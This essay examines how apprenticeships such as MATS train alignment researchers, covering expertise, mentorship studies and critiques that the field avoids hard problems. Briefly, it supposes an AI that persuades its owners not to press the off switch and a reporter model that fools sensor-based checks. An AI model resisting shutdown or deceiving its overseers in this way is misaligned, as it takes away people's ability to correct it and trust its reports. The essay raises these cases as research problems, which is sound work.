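The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expertise in 1986. *Routine experts* solve familiar problems quickly and accurately. *Adaptive experts* also understand why their methods work, so they can change or invent methods for unfamiliar problems. For example, one apprentice might train probes quickly and get good scores by following the steps, while another who is equally fast can also explain what a probe assumes about a model, and so predict which models it will fail on.

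Schwartz describes expertise in terms of efficiency and innovation. Routine experts are efficient but not innovative, while adaptive experts are presumably both. He calls someone who is full of original ideas but can't carry any of them out an "annoying novice". In his slides, he asks which route from novice to adaptive expert is best, and how anyone could find out. His question is close to the dispute about apprenticeships. Defenders want newcomers to become efficient first. Critics fear that these newcomers will stop at routine expertise, but the route critics prefer may leave newcomers as annoying novices.

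Apprenticeships could encourage adaptive expertise in several ways. When a probe works, a mentor could ask the apprentice to build a model on which it fails. This would take a few days and force her to understand why the probe had worked. She could also spend two of her twelve weeks on a problem without a score, such as the off switch, and look for the principles she had just used in her experiments. The results for social psychologists suggest that people apply a rule more widely when they practise it on many kinds of problem. Finally, she should sometimes choose a method before her mentor suggests one, even if she chooses badly.

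All of this takes time away from the paper that programmes expect and employers look at, and there is no direct evidence that it would work on alignment researchers. But it takes only two weeks, and the exercise with the failing probe would probably improve the paper too.

### When a good habit does harm

Training can also make someone worse at a later task, which psychologists call *negative transfer*. A driver who moves from France to Britain may look the wrong way at a junction. People usually correct such habits fairly soon because the new setting exposes their mistakes. A researcher who moves to a hard part of alignment may not get that feedback.

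Suppose the apprentice spends a week on her definition and becomes uneasy because she has nothing to measure. She starts counting how often a model stops when she tells it to, trains it until it obeys 98 times out of 100, and writes a paper on making AI accept correction. Her test can't detect an AI that would talk its owners out of pressing the switch, because in the test she always presses it. She has replaced the original question with one she knew how to answer, and her high score makes this hard to notice.

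Schunn and Anderson cite earlier findings that people experiment less systematically, and try less hard to isolate causes, when they want a practical outcome than when they want to understand something. Someone who spends a summer raising a benchmark score mostly wants a practical outcome, so programmes that reward better scores may encourage this way of working.

The opposite habit is to theorise without testing anything. A theorist might, for example, define correction for an AI with one fixed, explicit goal, when the models people train have nothing that corresponds to such a goal. The theorist can build on that mistake for years, whereas a colleague could point out the apprentice's mistake in a minute by describing the persuasive AI.

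On the other hand, the apprentice's mistake is more likely to be rewarded. She has a paper and a method that other people can use, while a theorist with nothing to show after a year will at least face awkward questions. Neither habit is clearly worse, and each person would benefit from some of the other's training.

The useful part of the experimenter's habit is asking early what would show that an idea is wrong. A counterexample described in words, such as the persuasive AI, can show that a definition is wrong. If she can describe a system that scores perfectly but clearly doesn't accept correction, her measure isn't ready to be a goal. She can still run the experiment to learn about today's models, as long as she doesn't treat the score as the definition.

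### A study that would measure transfer in alignment

None of these studies included alignment researchers, so any estimate of how much skill an apprentice carries over to a hard part of alignment relies on inference from students, psychologists and children. A direct study would be difficult but possible.

A study could start with applicants whom mentors would be equally happy to accept. The organisers would draw lots to assign them to three groups. One group would join an empirical apprenticeship, another would get the same pay and mentoring for conceptual research, and the third would do whatever they had already planned. This follows the minimum design that Sala and Gobet recommend, with tests before the training, an active control group and a group that gets no training.

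Everyone would take two kinds of test before the programme, at the end and a year later. In the near test, they would have to find a hidden flaw in an interpretability result they hadn't seen. In the far test, they would get a flawed definition of what it means for an AI to accept correction, a set of papers and a week to find cases that break the definition and then improve it. They would hand in answers on the first and last days so that researchers could see how much each person had learned during the week. Each test would need several versions of similar difficulty.

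Scoring would be the hardest part. An overall mark would be nearly useless, because experienced researchers agreed so little in the *TASTE* study. Judges could instead check whether each counterexample breaks the definition, without knowing which group its author belonged to. The judges should include both defenders and critics of apprenticeships.

With 60 people in each group, the study would have a little under an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is about how much the medical students differed. It would have about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A clear gain would therefore be informative, but a null result would not rule out a small gain. The three groups would need 180 people, one and a half times the size of MATS's summer 2026 cohort.

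A quicker version would copy the comparison between first-year and third-year students. MATS could give both tests to fellows in their first week and to a similar cohort in its last week. This couldn't separate the effect of the programme from that of anything else the fellows learned in those three months. But it would take each fellow little more than a week, and it would show whether people who have just got better at finding flaws in experiments are also better at finding them in definitions.

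## What mentors and short programmes add

Suppose an apprentice finishes a twelve-week programme with a paper, a strong reference and a job offer. She may have got the offer because she is now good at finding flaws in experiments. She may also have picked up her mentor's sense of which problems are worth working on. Or she may be no better a researcher than before, and have got the offer because a respected person now vouches for her.

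Skill at finding flaws helps an apprentice once she has a problem to work on. A sense of which problems matter affects whether she picks a hard part of alignment, but learning it from her mentor helps only if the mentor's judgment is sound. A reference could help her get a grant to work on a hard part, but it could also lead to a job testing jailbreaks.

### Knowledge that isn't in the papers

One reason for a newcomer to meet her mentor, rather than only read what he has published, is to learn his *tacit knowledge*. This is knowledge that skilled people use but haven't written down, often because they don't realise it matters.

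In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge passes between scientists. His best-known case is of laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, he reported that nobody had succeeded from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact. Nobody succeeded by learning from a "middle man" who hadn't built a working laser himself.

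In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that the copiers had not realised the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those with only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the longer wire stopped the laser from firing.

Such gaps can last a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of how well sapphire crystals keep vibrating, which Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

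A mentor in alignment can teach many habits that take a minute to explain and might save an apprentice a month. He might tell her to read fifty of the model's answers before she trusts an average, or to suspect a mistake in the data whenever a probe scores 99 per cent.

But nobody has built a working laser for the hard parts, so by Collins's standard every mentor is still a middle man there.

### Showing, coaching and stepping back

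In the 1980s, the education researchers Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman used the term *cognitive apprenticeship* for teaching a way of thinking much as a tailor teaches sewing. The expert first does the task while thinking aloud, so that the learner hears the reasoning as well as the answer. Then the learner tries it while the expert coaches her, and the expert gradually helps less until she can do it alone.

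Twelve weeks is enough to teach an apprentice to read results this way. In week one, her mentor explains why he doubts a plot. In week four, she interprets the plot and he asks what else could explain the result. By week ten, he speaks only when she has missed something.

Choosing a project takes much longer to teach. An apprentice would have to watch her mentor choose one, choose another with his help, and then choose a third alone. Three projects at twelve weeks each take about nine months, which would just fit into a programme with an extension if she didn't spend the extension finishing her first paper. Withdrawing support also has a drawback for the mentor, because the project slows down while she makes mistakes he could have prevented.

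Apprentices get a fair amount of their mentors' time each week, but not much in total. In a survey by Nature Portfolio (2025), 48 per cent of PhD students in the United States reported less than an hour a week with their supervisor. A MATS fellow gets at least an hour a week, or at least 12 hours over the summer. A doctoral student who gets only half an hour a week for 45 weeks a year gets more than 110 hours over five years.

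### Mentors who went on to win prizes

It is hard to tell whether good mentors produce good scientists, because good mentors also attract good students. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) reduces this problem. It uses records on 37,157 mentors and protégés (mostly doctoral supervisors and their students) in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017.

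They then matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who never did but who were similar up to the year of the prize on 11 attributes, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. If students choose mentors by reputation, both groups should have attracted equally good students. Among the prizewinners' students, Ma and colleagues counted only those who had graduated before the prize.

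Ma and colleagues found that the students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves. The factor fell to 2.1 after they adjusted for other differences, such as how many papers the students wrote with their mentor. The adjusted factor for election to the US National Academy of Sciences was 1.4. They attribute these results to tacit knowledge that future prizewinners pass on about choosing problems, framing questions and presenting results.

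However, students may have known more about these mentors than the records show. Someone who visits two laboratories can notice that one has better ideas, even if both have the same number of citations. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships* recounts Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates, most of whom had chosen their mentors quite selectively. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either had won.

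The students' early careers are some evidence against this objection. Both groups got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and the students of future prizewinners started with fewer citations, 28 a year compared with 37. They overtook the others only about ten years after graduating.

Mentors' contacts may also explain part of the effect. Ma and colleagues got nearly the same result when they repeated the analysis with students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. This doesn't rule out contacts, because a mentor who wins in 1990 can still nominate a student who graduated in 1978 for an award in 1995.

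If good mentoring makes people look slightly worse for their first ten years, a programme that compares mentors by their fellows' first papers may favour the wrong mentors. Alignment also has no prize that reliably marks progress on the hard parts, so nobody can yet identify the mentors whose sense of what matters is worth copying.

### Joining the mentor's agenda

Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentor. The paper's text implies that protégés who wrote no papers with their mentor had about 4.5 times the odds of winning a prize as those who wrote all their papers with their mentor, while its regression results imply a factor of 16 or more.

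This may not be bad news for apprentices, nearly all of whom start on a mentor's topic, because the measures cover a whole career. A student who leaves science after her thesis will have written most of her papers with her supervisor, on his topic, while one who stays for thirty years will almost inevitably drift away from it. The controls that Ma and colleagues list don't include career length, so part of the result may just mean that people who stay in science longer win more prizes.

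A summer on the mentor's agenda is therefore probably harmless, and may be the quickest way to pick up his tacit knowledge. The risk comes later. Suppose the apprentice studies her mentor's probes during the programme, turns that work into a paper during the extension, and then joins his team to build more probes. After three years she has never chosen a problem without him. She is well placed if his agenda leads to a hard part of alignment, but she has had little practice at noticing if it doesn't. Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that it is up to the mentee to branch out and use the mentor's tacit knowledge to break new ground.

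A second mentor might help her do that. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) measures the success of over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields by how many doctoral students each went on to supervise. Having several supervisors helped. Having supervisors with very different expertise made a scientist more likely to supervise many students, but also more likely to supervise none. An apprentice who learns from both an interpretability researcher and a theorist is making a similar gamble. She may find a connection that neither of them saw, or she may only half learn both subjects.

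A researcher's first mentor may matter less than the next one. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than doctoral mentors did.

### Short courses with no measurable benefit

Universities often run intensive courses to give new doctoral students a head start. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, tested whether these courses work by following 294 life sciences students at 53 American universities for two years. Forty-eight of the students had taken a course lasting between two days and eight weeks, just before or after their first year.

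Each student handed in a piece of research writing before starting the doctorate and after each of the first two years. Two biologists scored each piece without knowing who had written it. Feldon and colleagues also counted publications and asked students about their confidence and their place in the research community.

They made 115 comparisons between students who had taken a course and students who hadn't. Chance alone should produce about six differences at the usual threshold for significance. They found two, or four with a fuller set of controls. All of these favoured the students who had not taken a course, and none survived a correction for the number of comparisons.

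One group had only 48 people, so the study could easily have missed a gain of less than about 0.4 standard deviations. *When Do Workshops Work?* (Word, 2017) raises two further problems. The courses had different aims, so the results of those that taught statistics could hide a real gain in writing from another. The students who skipped the courses also went on to learn much the same things during their doctorates. Both points are fair, though Word wrote on behalf of people who run short courses.

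*An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* uses the term "short-format training" for workshops, boot camps and short courses. In a 12-week apprenticeship, by contrast, an apprentice works full time on one research problem, and her mentor comments on her own results rather than on exercises. The part of MATS closest to a boot camp was a month-long remote curriculum that Neel Nanda ran before his fellows started research.

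MATS fellows also have different alternatives from Feldon's students, who all had a laboratory and a supervisor whether or not they took a course. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise have done, 24 per cent said alignment research without a mentor and 21 per cent said a job at a technology company outside alignment. A programme could easily be better than those alternatives even if it would add nothing to a doctorate. Fellows who would have joined a good safety team anyway are more like Feldon's students, and any head start they gain might well be gone in two years.

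Two of Feldon and colleagues' explanations for their result should worry apprenticeship organisers. One is that people learn better when they spread the work out. Their paper cites an earlier experiment in which students who took a statistics course over six months understood it better than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. This makes MATS's extension look more valuable than its length alone suggests.

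The other explanation is the order in which people learn. Feldon and colleagues cite early evidence that graduate students don't get much better at designing experiments or analysing data until they can use the literature well and come up with testable hypotheses. Nanda's advice to start by running experiments is roughly the opposite. He may still be right about machine learning, where an experiment takes an hour, while one in biology might take a month. But fast feedback doesn't help much if the apprentice can't say what the experiment was supposed to test.

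### What fellows and mentors reported

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, is one of MATS's own evaluations and covers a cohort of 63 fellows. On ten-point scales, fellows reported average gains of 1.9 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.5 in technical depth and 1.35 in research taste. Fellows rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10, and 38 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. The median fellow made five professional connections and met five people who might become collaborators.

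The contacts are the most believable of these gains because a fellow can count them, whereas she can't check her own research taste that way. Students loved the boot camps too, but Feldon and colleagues point out that people judge their own learning badly and tend to overrate intensive training because it feels effective.

Mentors' ratings have other problems. Mentors thought that 77 per cent of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41 per cent could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and 16 per cent could found a research organisation. None of these measures concerns the hard parts of alignment. The ratings also describe how good the fellows were at the end, and many may have been nearly as good when they arrived, since MATS had accepted only 15 per cent of applicants. Feldon, Maher and colleagues found that small differences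 in graduate students' research skills grow over an academic year, so people who start ahead may improve faster in any setting.

Mentors and students often disagree about what the student is good at. In *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development* (2014), Feldon, Maher and colleagues asked both about the same students, and in most cases the mentor and the student named different strengths and weaknesses.

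MATS could get much better evidence with fairly little extra work. Its alumni already graded every fellow's research plan in that cohort, with a median score of 76 out of 100. If fellows also wrote a plan in their first week, and alumni graded both plans without knowing which came first, the difference in scores would measure how much the fellows had improved. MATS would still need a comparison with people who hadn't done the programme, but the evidence would no longer depend on self-assessment.

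### Too few people to learn from

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Its report describes a field with many promising juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations with money to hire often can't, because each senior researcher can guide only a few people before the quality drops. These organisations therefore look for people who need very little supervision.

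The report presents impressions from interviews and mostly doesn't say how many people held each view. MATS also has an interest in the report's conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. But the shortage fits other evidence. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 95 per cent of mentors said that taking one more fellow would leave them less time for their own projects. Ma and colleagues found that students tended to be less successful the more students their mentor had.

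Employers badly need to avoid hiring mistakes, so they rely above all on references from people they trust. An apprenticeship can provide such a reference, which makes it valuable even to someone who learns nothing from it. This reliance on references also makes hiring a poor measure of a researcher's judgement. Some organisations told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

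The interviewees called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine work. In the meantime, automation adds to senior people's workload. Interviewees said that junior engineers often accept bad AI-written code that a senior engineer would have caught.

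Programmes have few mentors for the number of fellows they take. Rocket and colleagues estimate that the field has about 500 technical researchers. Even if that number has since doubled and all of them mentor, each would have at least two fellows on average, given the 2,000 or more expected in 2026. Many researchers don't mentor at all, so programmes also rely on recent apprentices as mentors. MATS fellows are better off than most, with nearly one mentor each.

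Recent apprentices may be good enough teachers for some skills. *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) followed 336 doctoral students in biology for four years. Nothing the head of the laboratory did predicted whether a student's skills grew. But when postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a doctorate) took part in laboratory discussions, the odds that a student improved steadily were about four times as high. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the plausible range runs from 1.6 to 11 times and up to 57 per cent of the skill scores were missing by the fourth year.

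The skills in that study could be seen in a piece of writing, such as designing an experiment or considering other explanations for a result. Someone a year or two ahead can teach those skills, but has seen the outcome of only a few projects and so can teach little about which projects are worth choosing. The shortage of senior mentors therefore probably limits research taste more than it limits experimental skill.

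A mentor with one hour a week could spend less of it on code, because a research manager or a former fellow can point out that the apprentice's probe is tracking sentence length. Only the mentor can explain why he turned down four other projects before offering her this one, and what would have changed his mind. Once she knows his reasons, she can argue with them, which gives her some protection if his taste is wrong.

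## The argument that training pipelines teach people to avoid hard problems

The critics believe, roughly, that most mentors' taste is wrong in the same direction. If they are right, learning from a second mentor doesn't help an apprentice correct for the first one's taste. John Wentworth made their case in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*.

Wentworth calls the field's main fault *streetlighting*, which means working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, when the important problem lies elsewhere. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

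Wentworth takes it as given that most alignment research is like this, and refers doubters to earlier posts, including Soares's review of the field's research plans. He wants to explain how it happened, and he describes two mechanisms, only one of which involves anyone learning to avoid hard problems.

### Alice leaves and Bob stays

The first mechanism is a *selection effect*, a pattern caused by who stays in the field rather than by what they were taught. In Wentworth's story, two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, join MATS or a similar programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of the diamond in the vault. She learns why it is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on *debate*, a method in which AIs argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. After a few months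 he has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. But such progress is very hard to measure, while anyone can see Bob's results. If this happens across the field, most of the people left will be working on easy problems. Nobody in the story has learned a bad habit. Alice left because she judged her own progress accurately, a skill a good programme would want her to have.

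Wentworth grants that the easy problems may be the right ones to work on. Selection would produce the same field whether or not they are, because it doesn't depend on how important a problem is. The popularity of short empirical projects is therefore poor evidence about whether they matter.

He thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI also needs a safety strategy. One safety thinker tells him that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. Another has views that the executive can stretch to allow a race, so he adopts a version of them. Even a reviewer who thought the post did more harm than good agreed that companies have real incentives to think alignment is easy. This could affect apprentices because many of their mentors work at such companies. The mentors may be sincere, but people who think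 a company's approach is hopeless are presumably less likely to work there.

### Two rounds of funding

A hypothetical example shows how strong this kind of selection could be. Suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on tractable ones. In each round of funding, 10 per cent of those on hard problems and 60 per cent of those on tractable problems have results to show, and everyone else leaves. After one round, 10 and 60 people remain, and after two rounds, 1 and 36. About 97 per cent of the remaining researchers now work on tractable problems, although nobody has changed their mind about what matters.

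The table shows how the result after two rounds changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Left on hard problems | Left on tractable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone without output leaves | 1 | 36 |
| The same, but 195 of the 200 start on hard problems | 2 | 2 |
| Funders keep half of those on hard problems who show nothing | 30 | 36 |
| The same people succeed in every round | 10 | 60 |

Recruiting more people to hard problems achieves very little here, because nearly all of them leave. Patient funders achieve much more, but about 20 of the 30 people they keep on hard problems have produced nothing in either round, and the funders can't tell who is close to an answer and who is permanently stuck. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* raised this difficulty but offered no solution. If good work produces no visible results for years, it is hard to decide whom to fund and to persuade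 anyone else to fund them.

The last row drops the assumption that everyone working on a hard problem has the same chance of success in each round, however well they did before. If ten people are good at hard problems and succeed every time, all ten stay. The other 90 were making no progress, so it's less clear that the field lost much when they left. Selection does the most damage when even very good researchers make progress rarely and unpredictably. Another commenter suggests that great science can be like this, since Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions.

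So selection could produce the field Wentworth describes even without bad teaching. The example doesn't show that it did, because the success rates are made up. It also counts everyone who leaves as a loss, though Alice may well do more good in governance than she would have in the vault.

### Carol turns back

Wentworth thinks selection is the largest part of the explanation but not all of it, because individual newcomers also drift towards easy problems. His example is Carol, who starts on the same problem as Alice. She notices that tampering with the sensors can make a theft undetectable, so trial and error stops working. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. In Wentworth's view, this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. Within a few seconds she sees nowhere to start and turns back to something easier.

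Wentworth calls this *flinching* and thinks it happens by reflex. The justification comes afterwards, usually in one of four forms:

- Carol adds an assumption that makes the problem easier, and claims that the problem is impossible without it.
- She says she isn't trying to solve the whole problem, but that an easier version will still be useful progress.
- She says her work is meant for AI systems of the near future, which will then solve the harder problems.
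- Most often, she never asks whether the easier problem helps. The people around her act as though it does, and that is enough.

He notes that the first form is what Arnold's participants did when they had to solve a puzzle on the first attempt.

Flinching is the mechanism that involves learning. Carol doesn't need a programme to teach her to flinch, but a programme can affect what she learns from it. If she turns away from a hard problem in week two and has a paper and a job offer by the end of the summer, she has learned that turning away is rewarded. If her mentor notices and asks what she was about to try, she may learn to persist for longer. Wentworth mentions MATS only as one place where Alice and Bob might start, so the claim that apprenticeships teach avoidance goes further than his post does.

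Researchers can simplify a problem without avoiding it. In 2015, Soares said that MIRI's research was guided by asking what people still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. Carol could remove distractions by assuming that she has unlimited computing power. The vault problem would remain, because a reporter that imitates people would still match every label. If she instead assumed that nobody can fool the cameras, she would remove the hard part, and hardly any of the problem would be left. A mentor could teach an apprentice to check whether an assumption removes the hard part, which would take only a few minutes.

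### Telling a reason from an excuse

Wentworth says that someone argued out of one rationalisation will quickly find another. This makes his claim hard to test, because a researcher with a good reason for doing easy work gives much the same explanation as one who flinched from the hard problems. Carol's third justification, for example, is close to the strategy that Ryan Kidd says most of the field's money and people support. That strategy may be wrong, but its critics have to answer the arguments for it, whatever Carol's motives were. The reviewer who disliked *The Field of AI Alignment* complained about this kind of "armchair psychologizing".

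Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, offers some first-hand evidence in *What just happened?* (2026). He recalls OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, arguing that faster progress on algorithms would help with safety, because AI might later improve dangerously fast if computing power ran too far ahead of algorithms. Ngo now thinks he flinched away from the possibility that he could no longer take Altman's claims at face value. He faced that possibility only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would have added to the excess of computing power Altman had warned about.

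Ngo's account is candid, but it's one person's memory of a period he now regrets. It also describes a different kind of avoidance, since Ngo avoided distrusting a powerful person, while Carol avoided a technical problem she saw no way to start on. People could easily be prone to one and not the other.

Ngo more broadly criticizes what he calls *pragmatic alignment*, a community that justified its work by its expected effects on the world but almost never called out people who misused such arguments. The future could unfold in so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find one in which her project helps. In 2021, for instance, OpenAI was building WebGPT, a language model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers its advocates calling it an alignment project, arguing roughly that a model that can look things up will be more honest. This persuaded several researchers who cared about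 alignment to work on it. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

Ngo's history also bears on the idea that people can start with tractable problems and move to harder ones later. Leading researchers justified training models on human feedback as a first step towards overseeing AI whose work people can't check. Ngo concludes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. That seems too harsh, since fellows at MATS and Anthropic have studied how to get truthful answers on tasks that humans can't supervise. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers Ngo criticises, has also written a defence of the work on human feedback. Still, if senior researchers who meant to move on mostly stayed with the first step, an apprentice with the same plan shouldn't assume she will do better.

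Ngo is writing about AI companies, but his argument also applies to the Research Plan, in which MATS fellows explain how their project would reduce some danger. By the time a fellow writes it, she has spent weeks on a project that her mentor probably suggested, so she has a strong incentive to think of a scenario in which it helps. MATS is right to ask for this explanation, because otherwise she might never think about how her project would help. But she would learn more if she wrote the explanation before choosing the project, or wrote one for each of two projects and compared them.

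Ngo recommends that people state which beliefs their decisions depend on and admit when those beliefs prove false. An apprentice could start doing this on the first day. If she says that her probe matters because it will keep working on more capable models, and it fails on the next one, she should either drop the probe or explain why her reason for it has changed. Changing her reason once might be fair, but after three changes her mentor could reasonably suspect that she is making excuses.

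### When the easy problem is the right one

The same critical reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Suppose an apprentice can choose between a hard problem worth 100 points, which she has a one in a thousand chance of solving, and a tractable project worth one point, which has a 60 per cent chance of success. The hard problem would earn her 0.1 points on average and the tractable project 0.6, so she should choose the tractable project.

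Wentworth could accept this arithmetic but argue that Bob's results add nothing to the alignment of AI much smarter than people, in which case a high success rate wouldn't make them useful for that purpose. So the disagreement is about how much of today's work will still be useful later, which Wentworth's post takes as settled.

One commenter thinks Wentworth has also misjudged Alice. The commenter argues that no theorem rules out every practical approach to her problem or Bob's, and that people often conclude trial and error has failed when they have only hit the first obstacle. If so, a newcomer can give up too soon because she mistakes a worst-case counterexample for a proof that nothing will work. A programme could also teach that habit, which would keep people away from hard problems.

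### Weak work in other fields

Leo Gao, another AI researcher, is sympathetic to the view that most empirical work on current models is streetlighting, but in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment* he denies that the whole field has gone astray. He points out that many language researchers long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that missed the essence of language, yet the networks turned out to be major progress. He concludes that progress on a hard problem doesn't always look like an attempt to solve it, and that a few people do good work in any field even if most work is bad.

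Wentworth replied that he expects most work to be bad, but that in alignment the bad work also spreads best. Gao answered that AI research was much the same. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and when an influential paper on how models improve with scale first came out, hardly anyone noticed it.

Gao's examples show that a field can make progress while most people in it admire the wrong work. But sceptics of language models could see that they had been wrong, because larger models wrote better text. Someone who solves the vault problem may have no comparable way to persuade sceptics, because an honest reporter and a human simulator look alike wherever people can check.

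The exchange ended in partial agreement. Wentworth said that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as it seems to have. He still thinks that about 90 per cent of interpretability work is bad. Even by his standards, then, an apprentice who works on interpretability is not necessarily avoiding the hard problems.

### Who can see a starting point

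Wentworth blames recruitment for much of the flinching from hard problems. He says student clubs in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, supplied the field with fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks they know too little to see where to start on the hard parts of alignment, and he estimates that seeing this takes about the technical ability of a physics postdoc. The critical reviewer says he is wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars, but gives no figures.

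If the reviewer is right, Wentworth's explanation of why so many people flinch from hard problems no longer holds. The selection effect he describes would still exist, because even a brilliant researcher has trouble getting funding after two years with no output.

Commenters on *The Field of AI Alignment* offered other explanations. One doubted that the hard parts need a physicist's abilities, and thought it mattered more that someone could form new concepts and stay confused for a long time. Wentworth answered that he was thinking mainly of how much applied mathematics physicists know. In his experience, people usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they have already studied. Another commenter, whom MIRI had once supported, blamed MIRI, saying that when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that its whole style of theoretical work was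 doomed. If this is what put newcomers off, they were following an expert's public judgement and may not have been avoiding the problems because they were hard.

A third reviewer liked the account of flinching but questioned whether researchers need to face the central problem directly. The reviewer argued that people with good enough taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that it may be better to treat alignment as a science than as one big problem to solve. Curiosity does have an advantage, since someone who studies a question because it fascinates her has less need to invent reasons why it will save the world. But the argument for following curiosity depends on good taste, which is what a newcomer is least likely to have. Until she develops it, she may well be most curious about whatever her mentor and cohort find exciting.

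### What critics asked MATS to teach

*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, from 2023, makes a milder complaint. It says the programme left out things independent researchers need, not that it taught people to avoid anything. The letter argues that in a field without agreed methods, these researchers have to be unusually good at philosophy of science, research methodology and strategy. University students are supposed to absorb these from their supervisors over several years, which the letter considers a doubtful method even there, and more doubtful still in a programme of a few months. The programme's last seminar list before the letter included a debate on how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing, but almost nothing else on these subjects.

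An organiser replied that MATS already taught more of this than outsiders could see. The programme aimed to develop breadth, through reading and noticing gaps, and depth, through forming and testing hypotheses. It also aimed to develop originality, which the organiser said included working out which danger a project addresses, working backwards from it, and asking how one would solve the problem with unlimited computing power and time. That last exercise is the kind of simplification that keeps the hard part of the problem. The winter 2022–23 cohort also had several workshops on research strategy, and staff offered fellows regular one-to-one help with it.

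The letter's writer accepted that MATS was already doing most of what the letter asked for, but still wanted philosophers of cognitive science to give talks. The reply counts against the claim that programmes teach people only to avoid hard problems. It is weaker evidence that fellows learned to face them, because it describes what MATS offered, not what fellows took from it. A few workshops also compete with the rewards for finishing a paper.

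The writer also conceded that strategy matters less for someone who joins a team with a clear agenda, because junior researchers there don't set the direction. Another commenter understood that MATS aimed partly to place alumni in such teams. A programme with that aim could reasonably spend little time on choosing problems, even if nobody was avoiding the hard ones. This explanation is weaker now that employers value research taste so highly.

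Some of the letter's advice has also aged badly. It warned newcomers against paying too much attention to language models, partly because the AI researcher Yann LeCun had predicted that nobody would use models of that type in five years. Three years later, these were still the models most apprentices needed to understand.

### Who gets through admission

If apprenticeships filter out people who are drawn to hard problems, some of that filtering might show up at admission. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the same unsigned May 2026 analysis as the report on the taste test, gives figures for the summer 2026 cohort. Applicants ticked every track that interested them, and the table compares those who ticked "Theory" with those who ticked "Empirical". The percentages are shares of the people who applied.

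| Stage | Ticked Theory | Ticked Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 1,683 |
| Reached the mentors' streams | 229 (33%) | 638 (38%) |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 75 (10.9%) | 147 (8.7%) |
| Received an offer | 36 (5.2%) | 107 (6.4%) |

Mentors ranked applicants who ticked Theory slightly more often than other applicants, but MATS made offers to a slightly smaller share of them. Both differences are small enough to be chance. Theory applicants made up 31 per cent of all applicants and 29 per cent of those who received offers, so selection barely reduced their share.

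The clearest difference between empirical and theory applicants comes after ranking, when about 73 per cent of the ranked empirical applicants received an offer, compared with 48 per cent of the ranked theory applicants. Perhaps the streams that liked theory applicants had fewer places to offer. If so, the obstacle is a shortage of mentors or places for theory, which applicants could not fix by being more courageous.

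All these comparisons are less certain because the tracks overlap a great deal. MATS made 126 offers in total, but the two columns add up to 143, so at least 17 of the 36 successful theory applicants had also ticked Empirical. Some of them may have joined an empirical stream. Theory is also not the same as the hard parts of alignment.

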